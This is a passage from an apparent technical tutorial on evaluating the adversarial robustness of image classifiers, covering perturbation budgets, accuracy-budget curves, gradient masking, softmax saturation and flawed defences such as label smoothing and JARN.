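An epsilon has no meaning without the scale of the colour values. Many image classifiers standardise their input: they subtract the average colour value and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 and a researcher applies an epsilon of 0.03 to the standardised values. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the largest change is

$$0.03 \times 0.25 = 0.0075 \approx 1.9/255.$$

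The researcher meant to allow 0.03, or about 7.7/255, but the attack had only a quarter of that. The code runs without an error, and the defence looks strong. Finlay and Oberman's network with the weaker slope penalty lost more than half its accuracy when the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, so a mistake of this size could have more than doubled its measured accuracy.

The simplest safeguard is to make standardisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack works on values from 0 to 1. Dividing epsilon by the standard deviation also works (0.03 becomes 0.12) if the code also converts the limits of the valid colour range. Other scales cause similar trouble. If the inputs run from −1 to 1, an epsilon of 8/255 allows only 4/255 on the usual scale. Croce and colleagues mention custom input normalisation as one reason it takes so long to bring published networks into a common framework.

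Papers differ in both how they measure L2 budgets and how large they set them. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues divided the L2 length by the square root of the number of colour values and set the budget to $\sqrt{0.001}$, about 0.032. This equals an ordinary L2 length of about 12.3 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Scionis and colleagues used 3.0 for the same dataset.

### Customary budgets

Researchers usually choose an L-infinity budget of 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 or, most often, 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, although several of the older ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested were built for 16/255.

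Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers and say that these values are small enough for the true label to stay the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no paper that gave reasons for the particular numbers. To provide a yardstick, they measured how close together images from different classes can be. The budgets in the last column are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and, for the other two datasets, the ones for which they had trained networks:

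| Dataset | Smallest L-infinity distance between classes | Half of it | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.031 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.016 |

The limit is half the distance between two differently labelled images because the image midway between them is within that budget of both. The classifier can give the midpoint only one label, which is wrong for at least one of the pair, so perfect robust accuracy is impossible at that budget or above. All four budgets are below this limit. A budget of 0.3, reasonable for MNIST, would be far above it for Fashion-MNIST or traffic signs. However, the limit depends only on the closest pair in a sample, so it rules out budgets that are too large but doesn't show which smaller one is right.

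A common budget lets the maintainers of RobustBench run the same test on every network and stops researchers from picking the budget that makes their own defence look best. But a defence can be fitted to that budget. Risse and colleagues plotted accuracy against epsilon for networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found that the curves bent close to the training budget. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that budget, which improves the score without doing much for general robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that some networks on their leaderboard were designed for other goals, such as robustness that adapts to each image.

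Testing at only one budget was common. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for a single budget, and only five examined a wide range. The practice continues in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which ran FGSM, PGD and two other attacks at a software library's default budget of 8/255 and lists the missing range of epsilons among its limitations.

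### Drawing an accuracy-budget curve

The alternative is to plot robust accuracy for all budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such plots for studying robustness without first choosing a budget.

One way to draw the curve is to run PGD at a series of budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The step size has to grow with the budget. Ten steps of 2/255 are plenty at 8/255, but they cover only 20/255 and cannot reach the edge of a region of 64/255. To save time, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each image. If PGD succeeds at 32/255, the next run uses 16/255, and if that run fails, the one after it uses 24/255. Six runs narrow the range containing the smallest successful budget from a width of 64/255 to 1/255.

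The other way is to use a minimum-norm attack, which looks directly for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

The attack returns a fooling distance $d$ for each image, and robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d > \epsilon$, so one run of the attack gives the whole accuracy curve. Suppose ten images have distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. The network gets the image with distance 0 wrong without any attack. Accuracy is then 90% on clean images, 70% at 4/255, 50% at 8/255, 10% at 16/255, and 0% at 20/255 and above.

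Scionis and colleagues built a minimum-norm version of PGD that starts from the distance at which the label would change if the classifier were linear. Under an L-infinity budget, this distance is the margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. For the earlier two-input classifier, with a margin of 0.5 and weights (3, −1), that gives 0.5/4 = 0.125, which is the exact distance. On a real network, the estimate is only a starting point. The attack shrinks the allowed region towards the smallest perturbation found so far whenever it finds an adversarial example, and enlarges the region otherwise.

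The attack can miss the nearest adversarial example, so the distances it finds may be too long. The curve is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as is any accuracy measured under attack.

Each norm needs its own curve of accuracy against epsilon. Risse and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve horizontally. For a neural network, the curve's shape can change as well.

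### Checking the curve

The curve of accuracy against epsilon should start at clean accuracy, because a budget of zero allows no change to the image. If it starts anywhere else, the attack code probably uses different images from the clean evaluation or processes them differently.

Accuracy should also never rise as epsilon grows. Every perturbation the attacker may use at 4/255 is still available at 8/255, so a rise means the search at the larger budget failed. FGSM produced this error on the network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting. An evaluator can improve the curve by counting an image as misclassified at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded. This always removes any rise, so the evaluator has to check for one first.

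At a large enough budget, accuracy must reach zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, as Carlini and colleagues note, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other.

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) explain that if accuracy stays above zero at very large budgets, the attack may be failing to find good adversarial examples, which would make the whole evaluation optimistic. They argue that an evaluation should show the budget at which a defence breaks, rather than list the attacks it survived.

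Their own defence shows that the other checks depend on the scoring rule. They set it to refuse to classify 10% of clean images. A refusal counts as an error on a clean image but as a success on a perturbed one. Accuracy can therefore jump by up to about 10 points as soon as the budget exceeds zero, even if the attack has no fault.

Many published curves stop at budgets too small to show, on their own, whether the attack would ever break the defence. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters its input had 68.25% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255, the largest L-infinity budget tested. The attack did not take the filter into account, and the paper presents these figures as an upper bound alongside tests with stronger attacks.

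A curve can pass all these checks and still be too high at 8/255, because an attack may find distant adversarial examples and miss nearer ones. Other signs, such as a gradient-free attack beating PGD, can expose some of these failures.

### Accuracy against attack iterations

An accuracy-iteration curve keeps the budget fixed and increases the number of attack steps, so it shows how quickly the attack lowers accuracy. Dong and colleagues plot both this curve and accuracy against the budget. They call a defence more resistant if its accuracy takes 100 iterations to reach zero rather than 10, but note that the worst-case accuracy is zero in both cases.

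That extra resistance matters little in a white-box threat model. Carlini and colleagues write that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The accuracy-iteration curve is mainly useful for checking whether the attack has converged. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the reported figure is too high. The accuracy-iteration curve should eventually level off, ideally at the true robust accuracy for that budget, whereas the accuracy-budget curve has to reach zero.

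Accuracy after a few steps can be a poor guide to where the curve will level off. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (where "budget" means the number of steps) compared 10-step and 200-step PGD on 42 image encoders, each with five restarts. An encoder's accuracy after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with the accuracy it lost by 200. A scaled measure of how the margin changed during the 10-step attack correlated much more strongly with that loss, at 0.811.

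### When the ranking depends on epsilon

Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers. Their error rates convert to these accuracies under PGD:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| On a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty plus adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
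| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first among the four defences at 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use, so each could have led to a different conclusion.

Accuracy curves can cross because a network may be fooled by a tiny perturbation on some images but only by a much larger one on others. Suppose that one defence has half its fooling distances at 1/255 and half at 20/255, and another has all of them at 6/255. At a budget of 4/255, the first defence has 50% accuracy and the second has 100%. At 8/255, the first still has 50%, but the second has 0%. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two non-overlapping finite sets of budgets, there are two classifiers such that one is better at every budget in the first set and worse at every budget in the second, so there is no limit to how often two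 curves can cross.

Some reversals in ranking matter less than others. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES beat standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. The larger budget, about 38/255, exceeds the 0.135 at which the closest pairs of CIFAR-10 images come into conflict. That reversal is no reason to prefer standard adversarial training for small perturbations.

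### The Householder regulariser

The Householder penalty of August 2026, which avoids input gradients, shows how much the choice of budget can affect the verdict on a defence. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* starts from the fact that ReLU can be written as a matrix that depends on the input. If $z$ is the list of values entering a ReLU layer, then

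$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z + |z|) = (I - vv^\top)\,z,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 along $z - |z|$. The matrix $I - 2vv^\top$, which turns $z$ into $|z|$, is a mirror reflection known as a Householder reflection. For $z = (2, -3)$, ReLU gives $(2, 0)$, so the layer has added a correction of $(0, 3)$.

The method takes this correction at each layer $\ell$ and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result is a shift in the logits, $\phi_\ell$. The penalty is

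$$\sum_\ell L\big(f(x) + \gamma\,\phi_\ell,\; \hat{y}(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of logits, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's own prediction and $\gamma$ is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is large if adding a multiple of the shift would overturn the prediction. One epoch of training took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps.

The experiments used MNIST, with L2 budgets given as a fraction of the image's own length. An average MNIST image has a length of about 9.2, so a relative budget of 0.150 allows an ordinary L2 change of about 1.4. All the defended networks had trained at 0.075. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

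| Relative budget | Ordinary | Householder | Adversarial, 3 steps | Adversarial, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The Householder network matches both adversarially trained networks up to a budget of 0.020, but at 0.150 it trails the one given 40-step training by 15.70 points. According to the paper, this is because the expansion describes the network only near the original image, where few ReLUs have switched on or off.

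The match at small budgets is weak evidence for the method, because the undefended network does almost as well there. At 0.010, the undefended network trails the Householder network by 0.10 points, or ten images in 10,000. The result at 0.075 is more informative, because the penalty gains 6.5 points over ordinary training, compared with 8.2 for 40-step adversarial training.

Adversarial training leads at every L-infinity budget, and 40-step training is ahead by 35.19 points at 0.150. On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.150 allows an L2 change of up to 4.2, three times the largest L2 budget in the table, so the L-infinity and L2 gaps are not directly comparable.

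### Ranking defences by the whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets each. Under L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as epsilon varied. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

These shifts are less dramatic than they sound. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 defences had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, measured on 1,000 images, so a tiny change in accuracy can move a defence several places. Also, most of the 20 defences were trained against L-infinity attacks, not L2 ones. Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues show only one pair of defences whose order reverses at a budget larger than the usual one. Fixed-budget L-infinity rankings seem less fragile than the L2 figure suggests.

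To avoid choosing an epsilon, they score the whole curve. First they combine the defences into an imaginary best one. For each image, they take the longest fooling distance that any defence in the pool achieves, and they call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is

$$\mathrm{DOI} = \frac{\text{area under the defence's curve}}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}.$$

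A score of 1 means that the defence is the best in the pool on every image.

The area equals the average fooling distance. An image with fooling distance $d$ counts as correct at every budget below $d$, so it adds $d/N$ to the area, where $N$ is the number of images. For the ten images in the earlier example, the area is 8.1/255.

Suppose that defence A has fooling distances of 2/255 and 10/255 on two images, and defence B has 6/255 and 8/255. The frontier takes the longer distance for each image, 6/255 and 10/255, which average 8/255. A averages 6/255 and scores 0.75, while B averages 7/255 and scores 0.875. But at a budget of 9/255, A gets one of the two images right and B gets neither.

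The index can rank the top defences differently from accuracy at a single budget. Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, a defence by Gowal and colleagues has the highest index, 87.7%, ahead of two others at 83.8% and 83.7%, but its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 is 66.5%, compared with 67.8% for both of the others. On ImageNet, two defences 8.7 points apart at 4/255 have nearly the same index, 75.0% and 74.1%, because their curves cross at a larger budget.

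An average distance gives a lot of weight to images that are already hard to attack. Increasing one image's fooling distance from 20/255 to 30/255 raises the index as much as increasing another's from zero to 10/255, but only the second change improves accuracy at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger at small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

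The index also depends on which defences are in the pool. Adding a defence that beats the others on some images raises the frontier and lowers the other defences' indices, so Scionis and colleagues published a fixed pool for comparisons. Their attacks all use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could get a high index without being robust. A defence's index under one norm is also a poor predictor of its index under another. The defence that ranks first under L-infinity ranks 16th of 20 under L2.

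Even a complete set of curves averages over images, so two defences with identical curves could fail on entirely different classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between CIFAR-10 classes, and that L-infinity attacks reduce accuracy on deer especially sharply.

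## When the attack fails but the defence is not robust

Accuracy under FGSM or PGD is a good estimate of robustness only if the gradient leads the attack to a damaging perturbation whenever one exists. Researchers call it gradient masking when such perturbations exist but the gradient does not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models stated in the defences' own papers. The two that did not rely on masked gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it.

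Some of the seven defences deliberately disabled the gradient, for example by adding a step with no useful derivative or by changing the image at random. Attackers need special techniques against these defences. Smoothness-based defences rarely disable the gradient on purpose. Their gradients become useless as a side effect of training, so a researcher can produce a network with masked gradients unintentionally.

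### Small gradients with and without robustness

FGSM and PGD follow the input gradient, and a slope penalty trains the network to make that gradient small. If the penalty measures the slope only at the training images, it is equally low whether the loss is flat across the whole perturbation budget or only at the image, like $50d^2$ in the earlier example. The penalty therefore does not favour a robust network over a masked one.

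Penalties that look further out, such as LLR's, are less exposed, provided their search finds the steep part.

### Softmax saturation

A gradient can also vanish because computers store numbers with limited precision. Take two classes, and let $m$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other's. The correct class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the other class, $i$, has probability $p_i = 1 - p$. Written in the form that Croce and Hein use, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

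$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x z_y + p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Both factors shrink quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | $1-p$, exact | $1-p$, in single precision | $p_i$, in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 10, small gradients do not hinder the attack, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry.

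Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, has no values between 0.99999994 and 1. At a margin of 20, the computer therefore rounds $p$ to exactly 1, and the correct class's term disappears from the gradient. The other class's term remains, because the format can store very small numbers near zero. The attack now raises the wrong logit and ignores the correct one. Suppose raising a colour value increases the wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3. The attacker should lower the value, but the incomplete gradient has a positive sign, so the attack raises it.

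Beyond a margin of about 104, the other class's probability is also too small to store, and the whole gradient is zero. FGSM then returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point, so its result is the accuracy under small random noise. If the software computes the softmax in half precision, the correct class's term becomes zero at a margin of only about 8.

A network can reach large margins without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 10 turns a margin of 2 into 20, but the highest logit remains the highest for every image. The decision boundary and the adversarial examples therefore stay the same.

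The slope of the loss, however, shrinks by a factor of about six million. In the two-class case, this slope is $1-p$ times the slope of the margin. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the slope of the margin 10 times larger, but reduces $1-p$ from 0.12 to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Training can thus reduce a penalty on the slope of the loss just by scaling up the logits. This works only for images whose margin is large enough. If the margin is 0.1, the same multiplication makes the slope of the loss nearly six times larger. But large networks usually fit almost all their training images, so there may be few images with margins small enough to limit the scaling. A penalty on the slope of the logits can't be reduced this way, because scaling up the logits scales up their slopes too.

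Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The division changes no prediction, so any adversarial example for the rescaled network also works on the original.

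On the full test set, the original network had 81.30% clean accuracy and 78.94% accuracy under PGD. The PGD accuracy was the same for three step sizes, with and without momentum. AutoAttack, part of which uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect, reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation had largely avoided the problem. A later researcher who ran standard PGD on their network would have overestimated its robustness by almost 39 percentage points.

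### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produces large margins through its training procedure. Both networks, the first and the one that learns from its output probabilities, train with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The logits are divided by the temperature only during training. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a temperature of 50. With two classes, giving the correct one a probability of 90% during training requires a logit margin of 2.2 after the division, and so 110 before it. At test time, when the logits are not divided, a margin of 110 is large enough to make the gradient exactly zero in single precision.

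Ross and Doshi-Velez found this effect when they inspected the FGSM examples for their distilled networks. On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients had vanished, so the examples were usually identical to the original images. They failed to fool any network, including the undefended ones, which was a sign that the attack itself had failed. On SVHN, the gradients did not vanish in this way.

The distilled networks were not robust. On FGSM examples made for other networks, they generally did no better than undefended networks and often did worse. Ross and Doshi-Velez also restored the gradient with a small change to the attack, using a targeted version of FGSM that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. The factor on that label's logit is one minus its probability, which is close to 1 when the network is confident in another class, so the gradient does not round to zero. Under this attack, the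 distilled networks were as vulnerable as the others.

### Label smoothing

Softmax saturation is only one cause of masking. Label smoothing, a common training technique, has nearly the opposite effect on the logits and still makes PGD fail. Ordinary training labels give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, label smoothing gives the correct class $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and each other class $\alpha/K$.

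In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha = 0.9$, the value that gave the highest accuracy under PGD. The label is then 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. A network that matches these labels perfectly has a margin of only $\log(0.19/0.09)$, about 0.75, and no factor in the gradient is close to zero. This margin agrees with the range of logits that Fu and colleagues measured.

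They compared this network with an adversarially trained one at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 6.86% | 49.35% |
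| PGD with diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

By the standard tests in the upper rows, label smoothing is the better defence by a wide margin, and it adds almost no overhead. The last attack, which tries 20 starting points chosen to produce varied logits, shows that the label-smoothed network is robust on almost no test images. The adversarially trained network loses only about two points of accuracy between 20-step PGD and the strongest attack.

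A separate L2 attack also depended on its starting point, leaving 37.83% accuracy when it began at the original image and 8.49% when it began at a black image. Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing makes gradient attacks converge to poor local optima, but acknowledge they did not find out why. Logit squeezing, which also keeps the logits small, had failed in much the same way in tests by Mosbach and colleagues.

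In Fu and colleagues' transfer test, PGD examples made on an ordinary network, with no access to the defended one, left the label-smoothed network with 8.15% accuracy and the adversarially trained network with 85.15%. This result makes it hard to accept their view that label smoothing is still worth trying where a low level of protection is needed quickly and with little computation.

### Two regularisers that collapsed

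Two regularisation-based defences that avoid adversarial training now rank near the bottom of RobustBench. Their inflated scores seem to have different causes.

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, started from the observation that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look somewhat like the images themselves. Their method, JARN, trains for that resemblance directly. A small network converts the classifier's input gradient into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the result from a real training image. The classifier learns to produce gradients that fool the discriminator. Chan and colleagues reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

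| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, 7 PGD steps | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

JARN's accuracy is still falling steeply at the last column, losing 12.1 points between 10 and 20 steps, while the network trained on PGD examples loses 1.4. The attack had not converged, so 15.5% must be too high. Croce and Hein retrained JARN with the published code and found 1.89% accuracy under 100 steps of ordinary PGD with five restarts, and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Most of the error therefore came from stopping PGD too early, and the better attack removed only another point or two.

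Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking with a transfer test. PGD examples made on an adversarially trained network left JARN with 76.7% accuracy, far more than the 15.5% under the direct attack. They concluded that JARN's robustness did not rely on masking. They may well be right, since a longer run of ordinary PGD did break the network, but the test could not show that 15.5% was an accurate measure of JARN's robustness.

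More attack steps would not have revealed the other defence's weakness. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ReLU network with two penalties. One grows when the network gives different outputs for nearby images. The other grows when ReLUs switch on or off between two random opposite corners of the perturbation region around each image. The method needs no adversarial examples, and training took 3 hours on one GPU, compared with the 80 hours they cite for PGD training.

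Jin and Rinard reported 90.91% clean accuracy and 70.08% under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 56.8% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Their PGD attack was strong, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, but RobustBench lists the network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 1.35%.

Neither penalty involves a search for the worst perturbation. Random corners nearly always miss it, for the same reason that random signs did so little damage in the earlier FGSM example. The first penalty also resembles clean logit pairing, which collapsed under a stronger version of PGD. That resemblance may explain why PGD failed here, although the leaderboard gives only the score.

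Jin and Rinard later revised both the method and the paper. The new network had 40.54% accuracy under PGD and 36.90% under an extended version of AutoAttack, so the two measurements now roughly agreed. Clean accuracy was 69.95%, about 21 points lower than before. The approach evidently gives some robustness, but it reduces clean accuracy much more than the original results suggested.

### Catastrophic overfitting

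The FGSM-trained network in the JARN table has 94.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.01% under 20 steps of PGD. This is the catastrophic overfitting that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed during training.

FGSM training lowers the loss at only one point, the corner of the perturbation region that FGSM reaches. The network can do this by bending the loss surface so that the loss rises and then falls on the way to that corner, as $d - 10d^2$ does. FGSM then lands on a harmless point, so training no longer includes damaging examples.

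The accuracy of 94.5% cannot be a measure of robustness, because it exceeds the clean accuracy of 91.7%. An attacker would lower accuracy more by leaving the images unchanged. One known cause of such results is label leaking, in which FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation and the network learns to infer the label from it. Ross and Doshi-Velez avoided this in their adversarial training by computing FGSM from the network's predicted label instead.

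The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. In Jin and Rinard's comparison, FGSM training has 0.0% robust accuracy without early stopping and 46.3% with it, the latter under a 10-step PGD attack. Early stopping requires a way to detect the collapse, such as running PGD on a few images during training, and it limits how long the network can train.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty on gradient misalignment, called GradAlign:

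$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is low when gradient alignment is high, which keeps the FGSM examples close to the true worst case. Alignment alone gives no robustness, since a steep plane has perfectly aligned gradients, so the method still relies on the FGSM examples to make the network robust. It also needs double backpropagation, which uses up part of the time that FGSM training saves.

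Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of their network and of another trained on FGSM examples (43.21% on RobustBench) is within one percentage point of that of Mądry and colleagues' larger network, which was trained on examples made with several PGD steps. Training on a one-step attack can therefore produce real robustness, but testing with the same attack cannot confirm it, because the collapsed network has the highest FGSM accuracy of all.

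### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is a result that a working attack should not produce:

1. A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. With many steps, a white-box attacker should do at least as well as with one, so the iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local peak. The label-smoothed network shows this sign, with 67.17% accuracy under FGSM and 74.83% under 20-step PGD.
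2. A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. A white-box attacker is free to use any black-box method, so extra knowledge cannot make the best attack weaker. On Atzmon and colleagues' saturated network, a random search that sees only the output scores left 47.99% accuracy, while a version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss left 79.67%.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success. With no limit, the attacker can simply swap in an image from another class.
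4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Adversarial examples common enough to find by chance should be easy to find with a useful gradient.
5. A larger budget does not increase the attack's success, even though it adds many new perturbations to those already allowed.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read paper ballots, gives an example of the third sign. At a budget of 255/255, each pixel can take any value, so accuracy should have been zero, but one iterative attack left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy. Every iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss on this architecture similarly underperformed, so the paper changed the attack instead of reporting the network as robust.

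Croce and Hein's experiments suggest another sign of a failing attack, which is that PGD works best with a very large step. A step of $2\epsilon$ can move a colour value from one edge of its allowed range to the other, which makes PGD resemble an informed random search. On most networks, this works worse than smaller steps. On a defence called feature scattering, it worked better, leaving 57.31% accuracy compared with 66.79% for steps of $\epsilon/4$, but AutoAttack left only 36.64%.

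These signs show that an attack is working badly, but not why. PGD can do worse than FGSM just because its steps are too short to cross the region, as in the cybersecurity experiments described earlier. An evaluator should check the attack's settings before blaming the defence. The robust accuracy is not ready to publish in either case.

### Why passing is not proof

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not cover every case of masking. Four of the five signs compare one attack's success rate with another's, or with its own at a different budget. If all the attacks are too weak, their success rates can still fall in the expected order. The remaining test checks whether an attack with an unlimited budget reaches 100% success, but an attack can pass it and still miss the adversarial examples closest to the original input.

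In JARN's evaluation, FGSM did less damage than PGD, and transferred examples did less damage than the direct attack, as expected when an attack works properly. But the reported accuracy was 15.5%, while the true accuracy was at most 0.26%. CURE had passed similar checks, and its reported accuracy was also too high.

Stable accuracy can also be misleading. Researchers often rerun PGD with more steps and treat unchanged accuracy as evidence against masking. *MemLoss* (2025) does this for a CIFAR-10 network trained with its own method and TRADES. Accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. The paper presents this as a sign that the attack is reaching its full effect, without masking.

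The check rules out an attack that stopped too early, which was JARN's problem, but not a zero gradient, because extra steps cannot help an attack that never moves. Atzmon and colleagues' network, for example, had the same 78.94% accuracy under all six versions of PGD. *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack, which is better evidence that its network's gradients are useful.

Even when all the signs look normal, the evaluator has ruled out only some familiar failures, and an untried attack may still succeed.

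### Masking in TRADES-trained networks

Masking can also occur in a defence that researchers generally trust. TRADES minimises the loss on the original image plus a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for that image and for a perturbed copy:

$$L(x) + \beta\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compares the term to logit pairing, which researchers had abandoned because of masked gradients. It reports that TRADES sometimes masks gradients too, which makes it appear more robust than it is.

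*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, lists this finding among the field's unresolved contradictions, since many users treat TRADES as safe. According to Talluri's summary, masking depends on the batch size, the learning rate and $\beta$. A good result for one TRADES network therefore does not establish that another trained with different settings is robust. The original TRADES network seems largely unaffected. Its published accuracy was 56.43%, and Croce and Hein found 53.08% under AutoAttack, a modest drop compared with the collapses above.

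The proposed diagnostic is the first-order stationarity condition. If $g$ is the gradient at the attack's current point and $\delta$ is its current perturbation, the quantity is

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - g\cdot\delta .$$

A linear approximation predicts how much further the attack could increase the loss. A large predicted increase at the end of a run means that the attack has not converged, which points to a jagged loss surface. However, a saturated network would pass this check, because the predicted increase is also zero when the gradient is zero. The proposed remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images.

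Talluri built this diagnostic into a testing tool and reports that it correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. That figure is the tool's precision and does not measure how many masked networks it fails to flag.

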